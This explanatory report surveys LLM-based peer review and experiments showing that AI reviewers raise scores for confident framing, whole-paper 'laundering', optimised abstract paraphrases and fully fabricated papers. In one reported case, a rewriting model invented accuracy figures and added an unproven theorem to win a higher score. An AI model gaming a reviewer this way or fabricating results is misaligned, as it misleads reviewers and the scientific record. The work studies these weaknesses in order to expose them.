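# Persuasive but unsupported scientific writing that LLM reviewers reward

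## What an LLM reviewer reads and what it would need to check

In peer review, journals and conferences send a manuscript to experts in its field, who judge whether the work is sound and new enough to publish. Early-career researchers do much of this reviewing, nearly always without pay (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). In computer science, submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's large meetings, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

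Organisers and reviewers have turned to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, for help. An LLM reviewer is an LLM prompted or trained to write a review of a paper and, in most designs, to score it. Many LLM reviewers receive only the manuscript, which can be much more convincing than the experiments behind it.

### From manuscript to score

In the simplest design, the model receives the paper and a prompt containing a rubric, a list of criteria such as soundness, novelty and clarity, and writes the review in one pass. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewing agents that take a PDF and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. The rating is an overall score, usually from 1 to 10. Researchers who study LLM reviewers often set a threshold and count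 papers that reach it as accepted. A prompted reviewer generates the score as text, like the rest of the review, without taking a separate measurement.

The system that AAAI ran in 2026 is much more elaborate. As Biswas and colleagues describe it, software first converts each PDF into plain text with readable equations and tables, because the model misread both when it had only the PDF. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then goes through the paper five times with different instructions, covering the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness of the mathematics, and significance of the work. It can run small pieces of Python code for evaluations and correctness, and search the web for significance. It drafts a review from these findings, without scores or recommendations, then compares the draft with the paper, flags its own unsupported remarks, and revises. Reviewing all 22,977 papers took less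 than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

Some set-ups average the scores of several models, which cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent, and the errors of language models are not very independent. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, and of only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If any two models correlate at 0.49 and their scores vary equally, the average of *n* models keeps a share of 0.49 + 0.51/*n* of one model's variance. That is two thirds with three models, and still about half with a hundred. The variance that averaging can't remove comes from what the models share, and part of that may be real quality. Noise in the human scores lowers the 0.15, but a correlation that low makes it hard to believe that quality is all the models have in common.

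### Where conferences use LLM reviewers and where they forbid them

At AAAI-26, every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, without ratings, and at least two human reviews. People made all the decisions. AAAI's call for papers for 2027 continues the use of AI reviews without ratings, and assigned reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own.

Unofficial use is probably larger. The best-known figure comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a commercial text detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews and classified 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated. Emi writes for Pangram, which sells the detector. ICLR's rules at the time required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and made them responsible for its output. ICLR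 restated these rules when complaints came in.

The reliability of the 21% figure depends on how the detector handles text written partly by a person and partly by a model. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had language models polish reviews written before ChatGPT. Pangram's detector labelled 3.1% of the polished versions as AI-generated and none of the originals. Polishing alone can therefore explain little of the 21%. Even if every human reviewer at ICLR had polished their text, a 3.1% error rate would produce about 1,900 false labels among some 75,800 reviews, or 2.5 percentage points. The larger doubt concerns reviews in which a person supplied the main points and a model wrote them out. Saha and colleagues think the 21% likely includes such reviews.

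Other conferences restrict the practice or ban it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used in 2026. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish a review. ICML's *LLM Policy* prohibits, among other things, asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or having it write the full review. The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed to Policy A but used an LLM anyway, and they rejected 497 papers belonging to these reviewers. Their method mostly catches reviewers who paste model output unchanged, so the 1% is a lower bound.

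ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now permits limited LLM help if reviewers disclose it and also submit the assessment they wrote themselves. In a trial for 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) randomly assigns participating reviewers to work unassisted, with an LLM they can use freely, or with an LLM under more structured guidance. NeurIPS has also offered authors a Google tool that comments on their papers, and does not show its output to reviewers.

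### What a reviewer can check a text against

A reviewer can use the manuscript alone to check whether a number in the abstract matches the table, whether a proof is valid, and whether the conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. A language model can do the same where its reading and arithmetic are good enough.

Some checks require the literature as well as the text. The reviewer has to find out whether a cited work exists and contains what the authors attribute to it, whether somebody has already published the idea, and whether the baseline (the older method used for comparison) is the best one available. Other checks require the artifacts, meaning the code, data, logs and model files behind the results. The reviewer needs these to find out whether the authors ran the experiment at all, whether the code does what the method section describes, and whether the authors reported all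 the runs.

A text-only reviewer sees the manuscript but cannot search, open files or run anything. It can check the text only against itself and whatever it retains of the literature from training. That is some help with famous papers, but it excludes work published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The version of GPT-5 that AAAI used had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, and the reviewing ran from August to November 2025. Without search, it would have had no information about at least ten months of work in a fast-moving field.

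A reviewer with tools is a system that can search, read submitted code or data, or execute code. Such a system may not use a tool for every check the tool allows. AAAI's search stage looked for related work that authors might have missed, but it searched only published papers and excluded preprints. Biswas and colleagues ran a citation checker on the reviews and found one error among 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews, a real paper listed at the wrong venue. Their description of the system does not mention checking the references in the submissions this way. The Python tool tested formulas and snippets, but the system could not rerun an author's experiment because its input was the PDF.

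Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers, and their results loosely fit this division. With a single prompt, the model found 61% of the correctness errors but only 26% of the significance errors, which concern how a paper compares with earlier work. A dedicated stage with web search found 53% of the significance errors. Search may not be the cause, since the dedicated stage for the paper's story improved on the single prompt by even more without it.

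Human reviewers seldom check more than LLM reviewers do. AAAI accepts an archive of code and data with each submission but tells reviewers they don't have to look at it. A review can be good in other respects even if its range of checks is limited, and King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, even rate AI reviews above those of well-paid experts. But a careful review can still rest on numbers that nobody has verified.

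### Persuasion without support

An unsupported claim is one that the evidence behind a paper does not establish, even if it is true. Authors make such claims persuasive in several ways, and exposing them takes different checks.

Overclaiming is stating a result more strongly or more broadly than the evidence allows. Authors often do this by replacing a hedge ("may", "suggests") with a booster ("clearly", "demonstrates"). A close reader can catch this from the text if the paper reports its evidence in full. Polished framing is harder to catch, because a well-told motivation and a confident summary can make a modest result look like the answer to an important problem without a single false sentence for a reviewer to refute. Baumann and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average through automated rewriting alone.

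Unverified citations are references that nobody has compared with the works they name. Some cite works that do not exist, and others cite real works that do not support the sentence. A reviewer can tell which only by checking the literature. The last category is impressive results that nobody has tested, which a reviewer would need the artifacts to check. Such results need not involve fraud. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a survey by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat the traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A paper like this can be internally consistent, with correct arithmetic and honest tables, so the reader has to know the better baseline to see what is wrong.

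It was reasonable to treat good writing as a sign of good work, because careful papers were more often fluent and confident than careless ones. Writing a fluent paper in the style of its field used to take weeks, and people who could do it had usually read the literature and thought about objections. Authors who made bold claims under their own names also risked their reputations if the claims failed. Judging work by its writing was still crude and partly unfair, since it penalised good scientists who wrote poorly in English.

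Machine writing brings the two rates closer together. Careless work can now have fluent prose within minutes, so a reader learns less from seeing it. Several figures suggest that machine writing has become common. NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track got the maximum score from Pangram's detector, which means that every stretch of text appeared to contain machine writing. Submissions to ICLR rose, by Lee's account, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, although growth in the field accounts for some of the increase. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports an analysis in *Science* of over two million preprints, in which researchers who seemed to use AI raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on the field.

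The reputational risk of making confident claims has fallen less, because authors still sign what they publish. But reviewing at AAAI-26 was anonymous, authors lose little when an overclaim is rejected, and those with many submissions risk less on each. AAAI now caps submissions at ten per author and lists near-duplicate papers rewritten with an LLM among its ethics violations.

However, Emi found that papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores on average at ICLR 2026. Hasty authors may use AI tools more, or reviewers may have learned to distrust the style. Most of those reviewers were people, so we can't assume that an LLM reviewer would also score these papers lower.

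### An invented example

In a made-up example, a team compares a new method for sorting documents by topic with an older baseline. Training starts from random numbers, so the team runs each system three times. The baseline scores 69.5, 70.0 and 70.5 points; the new method scores 69.9, 70.4 and 70.9. The means are 70.0 and 70.4, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary between runs, is 0.5 for both.

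The gain is 0.4 points. To judge it one needs the standard error of the difference, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary if the team repeated the whole comparison:

√(0.5²/3 + 0.5²/3) ≈ 0.41

The gain is about one standard error. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, would be about 38% under a standard t-test. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −0.7 to +1.5 points.

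As far as the data allow, the team could write:

> Over three runs each, the new method scored 0.4 points higher on average than the baseline (standard deviation 0.5 for both). The difference is about one standard error, so these runs do not show which method is better.

Overclaimed, the same result becomes:

> The new method clearly outperforms the baseline, which demonstrates the value of our approach for document understanding.

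A paper can make these claims without changing any of its numbers. If the table gives the standard deviation and the number of runs, a reader or a text-only reviewer can refute "clearly outperforms" with the calculation above. They can also refute "document understanding" from the text, because the team tested only sorting by topic. If the team had left out the standard deviation, a reader could object to the omission but could not show that "clearly outperforms" goes beyond the data.

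Now suppose that the paper also contains this sentence:

> We ran each system three times and report every run.

A reviewer cannot refute it by reading the manuscript. If the team ran the new method ten times and kept the best three, the manuscript would look the same, and a reviewer could find the other seven runs only in the logs. Or suppose the table gives a standard deviation of 0.05, by mistake or fabrication. The standard error drops to 0.04, the gain is nearly ten times as large, and the reported numbers now support "clearly outperforms", which failed before. To object, a reviewer would need the scores of the six runs.

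## Experiments that change the wording and keep the findings

A text-only reviewer's score may depend on how the authors phrase their results. Comparing the scores of different papers is a poor way to measure this, because a confident paper's high score may reflect better work.

One such comparison covered over 99,000 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that, in many fields, the linguistic complexity of an abstract was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's score than with the experts' score. This suggests that ChatGPT responds to the complexity itself, but the expert scores were department-level proxies, which correlate weakly with almost everything because they blur the differences between individual articles.

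### One paper in two versions

Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the same LLM reviewer two versions of a paper that differ in wording, using the same prompt, and subtracting one score from the other. The topic, method, data and quality of the idea are the same in both versions, so their effects on the score cancel out. Such a version, called a content-preserving rewrite, changes wording or emphasis but should leave the methods, results and claims as they were.

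The subtraction doesn't remove noise, because an LLM reviewer can give the same text different scores on different runs. Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, measured this by having each of six models review ten papers ten times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation of the overall score was about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

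A single pair of reviews is therefore almost useless for measuring the effect of a change in wording. If one score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7, even if the wording is unchanged. Averaged over 504 papers, that falls to 0.7/√504 ≈ 0.03 points, or about 0.08 with Gemini's noisier scores, so a large enough experiment can detect small effects.

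### Confident and cautious versions of 504 papers

Vasu and colleagues selected 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper twice, once in a confident style with more boosters and fewer hedges, and once in a cautious style with fewer boosters and more hedges. Its instructions were to keep all facts, numbers and citations, and to leave the substance and scope of each claim unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately. They saw the text, tables and equations but no figures or appendices, and they had no tools.

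All six models gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the cautious one, and each difference was statistically significant. The last two columns give the number of decision flips, cases in which the two versions of a paper fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. Vasu and colleagues set the threshold at 4.5, so a score of 5 counts as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Tie | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
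|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The models preferred the confident version 1.3 (Gemini) to 7.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) times as often as the cautious one. These ratios make the effect look larger than it is because they leave out ties. GPT-5.5's ratio was 2.7, but it gave both versions the same score for 72% of the papers, and its average scores differed by only 0.14 points. The average gap was 0.41 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.78 for GLM 4.7, the largest of the six. Across all models, 85% of the pairs differed by one point or less.

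The share of decisions that flip depends heavily on how close a model's scores are to the decision threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave these papers about 4.4 on average, so many were right at the threshold and a small change in score could flip the decision. Gemma 3 preferred the confident versions almost as strongly, but its scores averaged around 7 and its decisions rarely changed.

Noise also flips decisions, and a second comparison on the same 504 papers shows how often. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in the style of a native and of a non-native writer of English. Both versions were grammatical but differed in vocabulary and sentence structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no significant preference between them, yet it accepted only the native version of 7.5% of the papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%. Its decision therefore changed for 16% of the papers without any systematic effect.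 A good part of the 21.0% in the confidence experiment is probably also noise. Subtracting the 2.8% that flipped in the other direction gives a better measure of the effect of confidence, about 18 percentage points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same subtraction gives 5 points.

None of the six models significantly preferred native to non-native English. To check whether the models could tell the rewrites apart, Vasu and colleagues told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often, compared with 4.3 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 times for Gemini. The models could therefore detect the difference, but without the instruction it mostly didn't affect their overall scores. Confident wording had more effect. When the experimenters combined the two changes on 126 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident non-native version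 higher for 24% of them and the cautious native version higher for 4%.

The preference also held for both accepted and rejected papers, except with Gemini on rejected ones, and it persisted when the reviewing prompt changed. With two shorter neutral prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred the confident version more than seven times as often as the other version. Its scores were also the closest to those of human reviewers, so a model can agree with people on average and still have this preference.

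### Mostly a penalty for heavy hedging

The comparison doesn't establish that authors gain by sounding sure of themselves, because Claude Opus 5 moved the cautious versions much further from normal writing than the confident ones. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions changed modestly, to 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, while the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. At these rates, a 6,000-word paper would have about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the cautious one.

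Few authors hedge that much. In the cautious version of a passage from Vasu and colleagues' own paper, a study "appears challenging", and a framework is "intended to" serve its purpose "while seeking to" preserve content. A human reader might also think less of a nine-page paper written this way.

The scores of the unmodified papers make it possible to separate the two ends:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious |
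|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored the confident versions significantly below the originals, and the other two models showed no significant difference. So for most of the models, the gap between the confident and cautious versions comes mainly from the low scores of the cautious versions.

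Gemini scored both rewrites well below the original, the confident one by 0.55 points and the cautious one by 0.77, so rewriting in either direction seems to have lowered the scores. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 5 had instructions to delete every reference to an appendix, which may have made the papers look less complete. Comparing the two rewrites with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because both went through the same process.

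Vasu and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of hedges and boosters. Software edited the rewrites using word lists and simple rules, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini reviewed the results. Increasing hedges in the confident versions from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words lowered the scores from all three models. Removing the added boosters significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. The researchers conclude that hedging consistently lowers the models' scores, but boosters do not reliably raise them.

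The third edit makes this less certain, because adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered the scores that all three models gave. GPT-5.5 scored the edited version lower for 21% of the papers and higher for 7%, almost the same result as for added hedges (23% and 7%), and Gemini's two results are similarly close. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted much more strongly to hedges, and the hedging edit inserted about three times as many words. Some of the penalty may be for the clumsy or contradictory sentences that software can produce when it inserts words by rule, such as one in which a result both "may" hold and "clearly" does. The low scores of the cautious versions, which Claude Opus 5 wrote fluently, are better evidence that heavy hedging lowers scores.

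### Whether the claims stayed the same

The paired design depends on the two versions making the same claims, and the examples Vasu and colleagues print from their own paper show how difficult that is. In the original passage, papers in different styles "also differ in their research content and quality". In the confident version they "invariably differ", a claim that a single exception would refute, though the original allows for exceptions. Another original passage says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, a requirement the experimenters then have to check. The confident version states as fact that the rewrite "preserves" the content.

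The experimenters checked the rewrites with automatic measures. Both versions scored at least 0.998 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, computed from numerical representations of each passage. AlignScore, a model that estimates whether two texts agree factually, gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the cautious ones. Without the hedges and boosters, the score for the cautious versions rose to 0.935. About 80% of the sentences in the confident versions and 72% in the cautious ones were identical to the original.

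These measures are good evidence that topics, terms and numbers survived. They are much weaker evidence about the strength of claims, because changing "tend to" into "invariably" in a few sentences barely changes an average over a whole paper. The lower AlignScore of the cautious versions may even be correct, since saying that something may be true is different from saying that it is true.

Such drift affects the confident and cautious versions differently. If a confident version claims slightly more than the evidence allows, a good reviewer should score it lower, so drift can't justify a preference for it. A cautious version that claims less offers a smaller contribution, so it may deserve some of its lower score. This is a serious limitation because the cautious versions account for most of the effect.

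### Which kinds of framing matter

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied six aspects of a paper's presentation, one at a time and in both directions. It used 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores, so that very weak and very strong papers were equally common. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each produced 12 versions of every paper, 2,880 in all. Five models reviewed these versions under a standard prompt and a strict one.

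The table gives the change from the original's overall score, averaged over all rewriters, reviewers and prompts. The last column is the difference between the two directions.

| What the rewriters varied | More | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported comparisons (evidence framing) | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty (novelty stance) | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
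| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical expression | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Novelty stance is the closest to what Vasu and colleagues tested, and it showed the same asymmetry. Cautious framing lowered scores almost twice as much as assertive framing raised them. Narrowing the stated scope also lowered scores more than broadening it raised them. Evidence framing had about the same effect in both directions, so drawing attention to favourable comparisons apparently helps authors about as much as playing them down hurts. The share of reviews scoring 6 or more differed between the two directions by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty stance and 9 for scope.

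Complex vocabulary and syntax made practically no difference, which agrees with the weak effect of native-like English. The correlation between complex abstracts and higher ChatGPT scores in the Research Excellence Framework articles may therefore be due to something else about those abstracts, although that study used a different model and scored different kinds of papers.

The effect of rewording varied a good deal between models. Scores rose by an average of 0.44 points when Claude Opus 4.8 reworded papers to emphasise the evidence, but by only 0.14 when GPT-5.5 did. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's evidence-focused versions lower than the originals, by about 0.4 points for papers that had started between 4 and 7. The most favourable combination raised scores by 0.93 points. An author who doesn't know which model will review the paper can't count on any particular gain.

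The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered overall scores by an average of 1.36 points, but Li and colleagues found that it did not consistently make the models more or less sensitive to wording. If anything, the average score difference between emphasised and played-down evidence grew from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one. A conference that added such a warning to its prompt would get harsher reviews, probably with the same bias.

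Li and colleagues also report that rewriting tended to raise low scores and lower high ones. Under the standard prompt, emphasising the evidence added 1.05 points on average if the original had scored 3 or less, and subtracted 0.19 if it had scored 8 or more. Much of this is probably regression to the mean. A paper with an unusually low score in one noisy review will usually do better in the next, even if it is unchanged. The experiment produced 42,396 reviews of 4,200 manuscripts by five models under two prompts, or about one per combination, so each original's score came from a single noisy review. Among the papers that GPT-5.5 had scored 3 or less, even the versions in which the GPT-5.5 rewriter played down the evidence gained half a point. The differences in the table do not have this problem, since the rewrites in both directions share the same original.

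These versions are even less certain to have preserved the findings than those in the confidence experiment. Li and colleagues let the rewriting models change captions, tables and the presentation of results throughout a paper. They told the models to keep the methods, values and conclusions, but their software checked only structural elements such as citation keys, labels, code and the bibliography. They describe preserving the content as a soft constraint. Emphasising a reported comparison can also help readers who would otherwise have missed it, but novelty stance and evidence framing moved the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation.

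### Rewriting whole papers or only the abstract

Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite whole papers to please an LLM reviewer, rather than change one aspect at a time. They call this paper laundering. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across 24 conditions, which combined four rewriting prompts, two GPT models as rewriters and three reviewing models. Each condition used the same 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Scores rose much more often than they fell for every reviewing model. One rewrite cost about 25 cents.

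This experiment comes close to what a careless author might do, but it is a poor test of wording alone because the rewriting model could also add missing content, even though it had no new experiments to report. The model received the earlier AI review, with its score and list of weaknesses, and instructions to address every weakness and aim for a 10. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained a section with invented accuracy figures for different settings of the method, and another had gained a theorem without a proof.

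So part of the 0.45 may be a reward for fabricated results. Five papers are too few to show how large that part is, especially since the experimenters chose them from papers with large gains.

Other changes seem able to outweigh any harm from a moderate amount of hedging. The laundered papers' scores rose even though the rewriting model added an average of 52 hedging words per paper and removed 29, a net gain of 23. It also added about 10 more emphasis words than it removed. This result may still be consistent with the penalty for hedging, because the cautious rewrites of Vasu and colleagues would add many more hedges, about 70 in a 6,000-word paper. The two teams also used different word lists, and the model probably added some of the hedges in response to a reviewer's complaint about an overclaim.

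The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores by more than Claude did. Both rewriters were GPT models, so this would fit language models' known tendency to prefer text from their own family.

Rewording only the abstract can raise an LLM reviewer's rating of a paper. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) compares several ways of rephrasing an abstract while leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. A full rewrite of the abstract had the highest success rate and the largest average gain with both reviewing models. Individual ratings could rise from 3, a rejection, to 6, a borderline acceptance. The method also raised ratings for *Nature Communications* papers reviewed under journal criteria, though this test covered only 20 papers.

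*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes a study by Kaneko that also changed only the abstract. The study searched for the best paraphrase by generating candidates, having a model review the paper with each one, and using the scores to guide the next round. This took over 2,000 model calls per paper. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* itself reports a larger average gain, 1.21 points, from repeatedly revising the presentation using the reviewer's feedback.

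Gains from a search that keeps the highest-scoring of many rewrites need a stricter check than gains from a single rewrite, because the search also selects for reviews that scored high by chance. If an unchanged paper's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of ten reviews will average about 0.77 points above the paper's mean. Scoring the selected version with a fresh review removes this bias.

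The abstract may matter so much because some models rely on it when they answer questions about the paper. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether one paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. Its answers were essentially the same whether it had only the title and abstract, those plus the introduction, or the full text. This was one example with an older model, and the system retrieved passages from the paper instead of reading it all at once.

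The same team also had a model write sentences that exaggerated a paper's contribution without giving any data, and added them to the abstract and conclusion. GPT-4o reviewed each version five times, scoring it from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4, and the team concluded that exaggerated language influences the model.

The individual scores only weakly support that conclusion. The original received 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85, and the version with praise received 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88. The average scores differ by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. If the praise had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time. Even if the difference were statistically significant, it would come from only one paper.

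### Clear writing deserves some credit

One objection to all of these experiments is that reviewers should reward good presentation, since readers benefit from a clear paper and most conferences ask reviewers to rate clarity. Discussing paper laundering, Baumann and colleagues reply that the changes are purely textual and serve the AI reviewer's preferences, that nobody checks them, and that laundered papers become more alike. These are good reasons to dislike the practice, but they don't show that the rewritten papers didn't deserve higher scores, and the experimenters did not have people review both versions.

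The separate ratings in the confidence experiment are better evidence that the models weren't just rewarding text that was easier to read. Vasu and colleagues asked for ratings of soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, as well as an overall score. All six models rated the confident versions higher for soundness, significance and evidence, even though the tables, numbers and experiments were the same in both versions. Only three rated them higher for clarity, the rating that easier reading should have raised most reliably. In the comparison of native and non-native English, four models rated the native version higher for clarity and mostly left the other ratings unchanged, which is how a reviewer should treat a difference in style.

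LLM reviewers may have some reason to mark down hedged papers, because hedges can carry information. An author who writes that a result "may" generalise has perhaps seen a case in which it didn't, and knows the data better than any reviewer. Among papers by honest authors, more hedging would then go along with weaker evidence, so a reviewer could reasonably treat hedges as a hint when a paper gives little detail about its evidence. But hedging is a bad reason to lower the evidence rating of a paper that reports its results in full, because the reviewer can look at them directly. Hedges also stop being a useful hint once authors know that reviewers mark them down, since hedges are easy to delete and authors who stay cautious would get lower ratings.

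Human reviewers also respond to style. Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when the abstract is in non-native-like English. They also cite a study of the journal *Stroke*, which found lower acceptance rates for submissions from countries where English is not the main language, after allowing for other differences. By contrast, native-like English hardly affected the six LLM reviewers' overall scores.

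Vasu and colleagues did not give the confident and cautious versions to human reviewers, who might dislike 82 hedges in a paper as much as LLM reviewers do. An LLM reviewer could therefore be no more biased than the person it replaces. But even if the average bias were equal, authors could exploit it more easily in an LLM. Confident writing may impress one person and irritate the next, and an author can't know in advance who will review the paper. A rewrite that raises one model's score often raises the scores of others, and an author can test it on those models before submitting.

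### Why this is not yet a reward for unsupported claims

These experiments show that LLM reviewers are sensitive to wording, but not that they reward unsupported claims, because the experimenters tried not to change how well the evidence supported the claims. Suppose that a method beats its baseline by a wide margin over many runs. If an author changes "the results suggest an improvement" to "the method clearly outperforms the baseline", the claim becomes more confident but the evidence still supports it. A higher score would then be an undeserved reward for style, not for an unsupported claim. The same edit to a paper with three runs and a gain of one standard error would be overclaiming, which Vasu and colleagues, and Li, Wang and colleagues, told their rewriters to avoid.

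Half of the papers in the confidence experiment were rejected submissions, so some must have contained unsupported claims to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favored confident wording in the rejected papers, scoring the confident version higher for 37% and the cautious version higher for 5%, compared with 44% and 6% for accepted papers. But conferences reject papers for many reasons, including lack of novelty, and the results do not separate out the papers with insufficient evidence.

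A direct test would need four versions of each paper, presenting strong and weak evidence in both confident and cautious wording. A good reviewer would accept confident wording when the evidence is strong and lower the score for it when the evidence is weak. A reviewer that raises the score for confident wording by the same amount in both cases is responding to the wording without checking it against the evidence. An experimenter who varies only the wording can't tell these reviewers apart.

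## Experiments with invented papers that report no real research

A more direct way to test whether LLM reviewers reward unsupported claims is to give them fabricated papers, which report experiments nobody carried out. Because there are no data, the experimenter doesn't have to judge how strong a claim the data allow. An LLM reviewer that gives such a paper a score high enough for acceptance has rewarded unsupported claims, whatever led to the score.

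### Six hundred papers and two thresholds

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test with papers written by GPT-5. The model first proposed 25 topics of the kind ICLR receives, such as language models that run on less than a watt. A writing agent then produced complete papers on each topic, with invented data and figures plotted from them. For each topic, it wrote four papers using each of five presentation strategies and four more using all five at once, for a total of 600 papers. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), an automated check of the project's code, confirms this count.

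Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed only the text of the papers, using the same rubric. The average of their overall scores determined the outcome.

An average score is hard to interpret without scores for real papers, so Jiang and colleagues had the panel review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, sampled to match the conference's mix of scores and decisions. They derived two acceptance thresholds from the results. At the higher threshold, 7, the panel accepts about the same share of real papers as the conference did (31.73%). The lower threshold, 6.667, was set so that the conference had accepted at least half of the real papers scoring at or above it.

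The value 6.667 is 20 divided by 3. If each of the three models gives a whole number, their average changes in steps of one third, so the two thresholds are one step apart. A calibration on 200 papers can't set a threshold much more precisely than that. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the calibrated threshold was off by about 0.26 points, so the two acceptance rates are best read as a range.

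| Strategy | What the papers did | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | Any reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | Reported very large improvements and presented them as an advance for the field | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Statistical display | Gave precise p-values, confidence intervals and tidy extra experiments | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish | Kept terms, cross-references, digits and layout consistent throughout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
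| Flawed proof | Included a formal theorem whose proof had a subtle error | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Selected baselines | Chose comparisons that favoured the method and left out the variance | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| All five | Combined the strategies | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The ACL's online record of *BadScientist* gives the highest acceptance rate as 18%. This is almost certainly an error, since no set-up had a rate below 32% and the paper's project page gives the highest rate as 82.0%.

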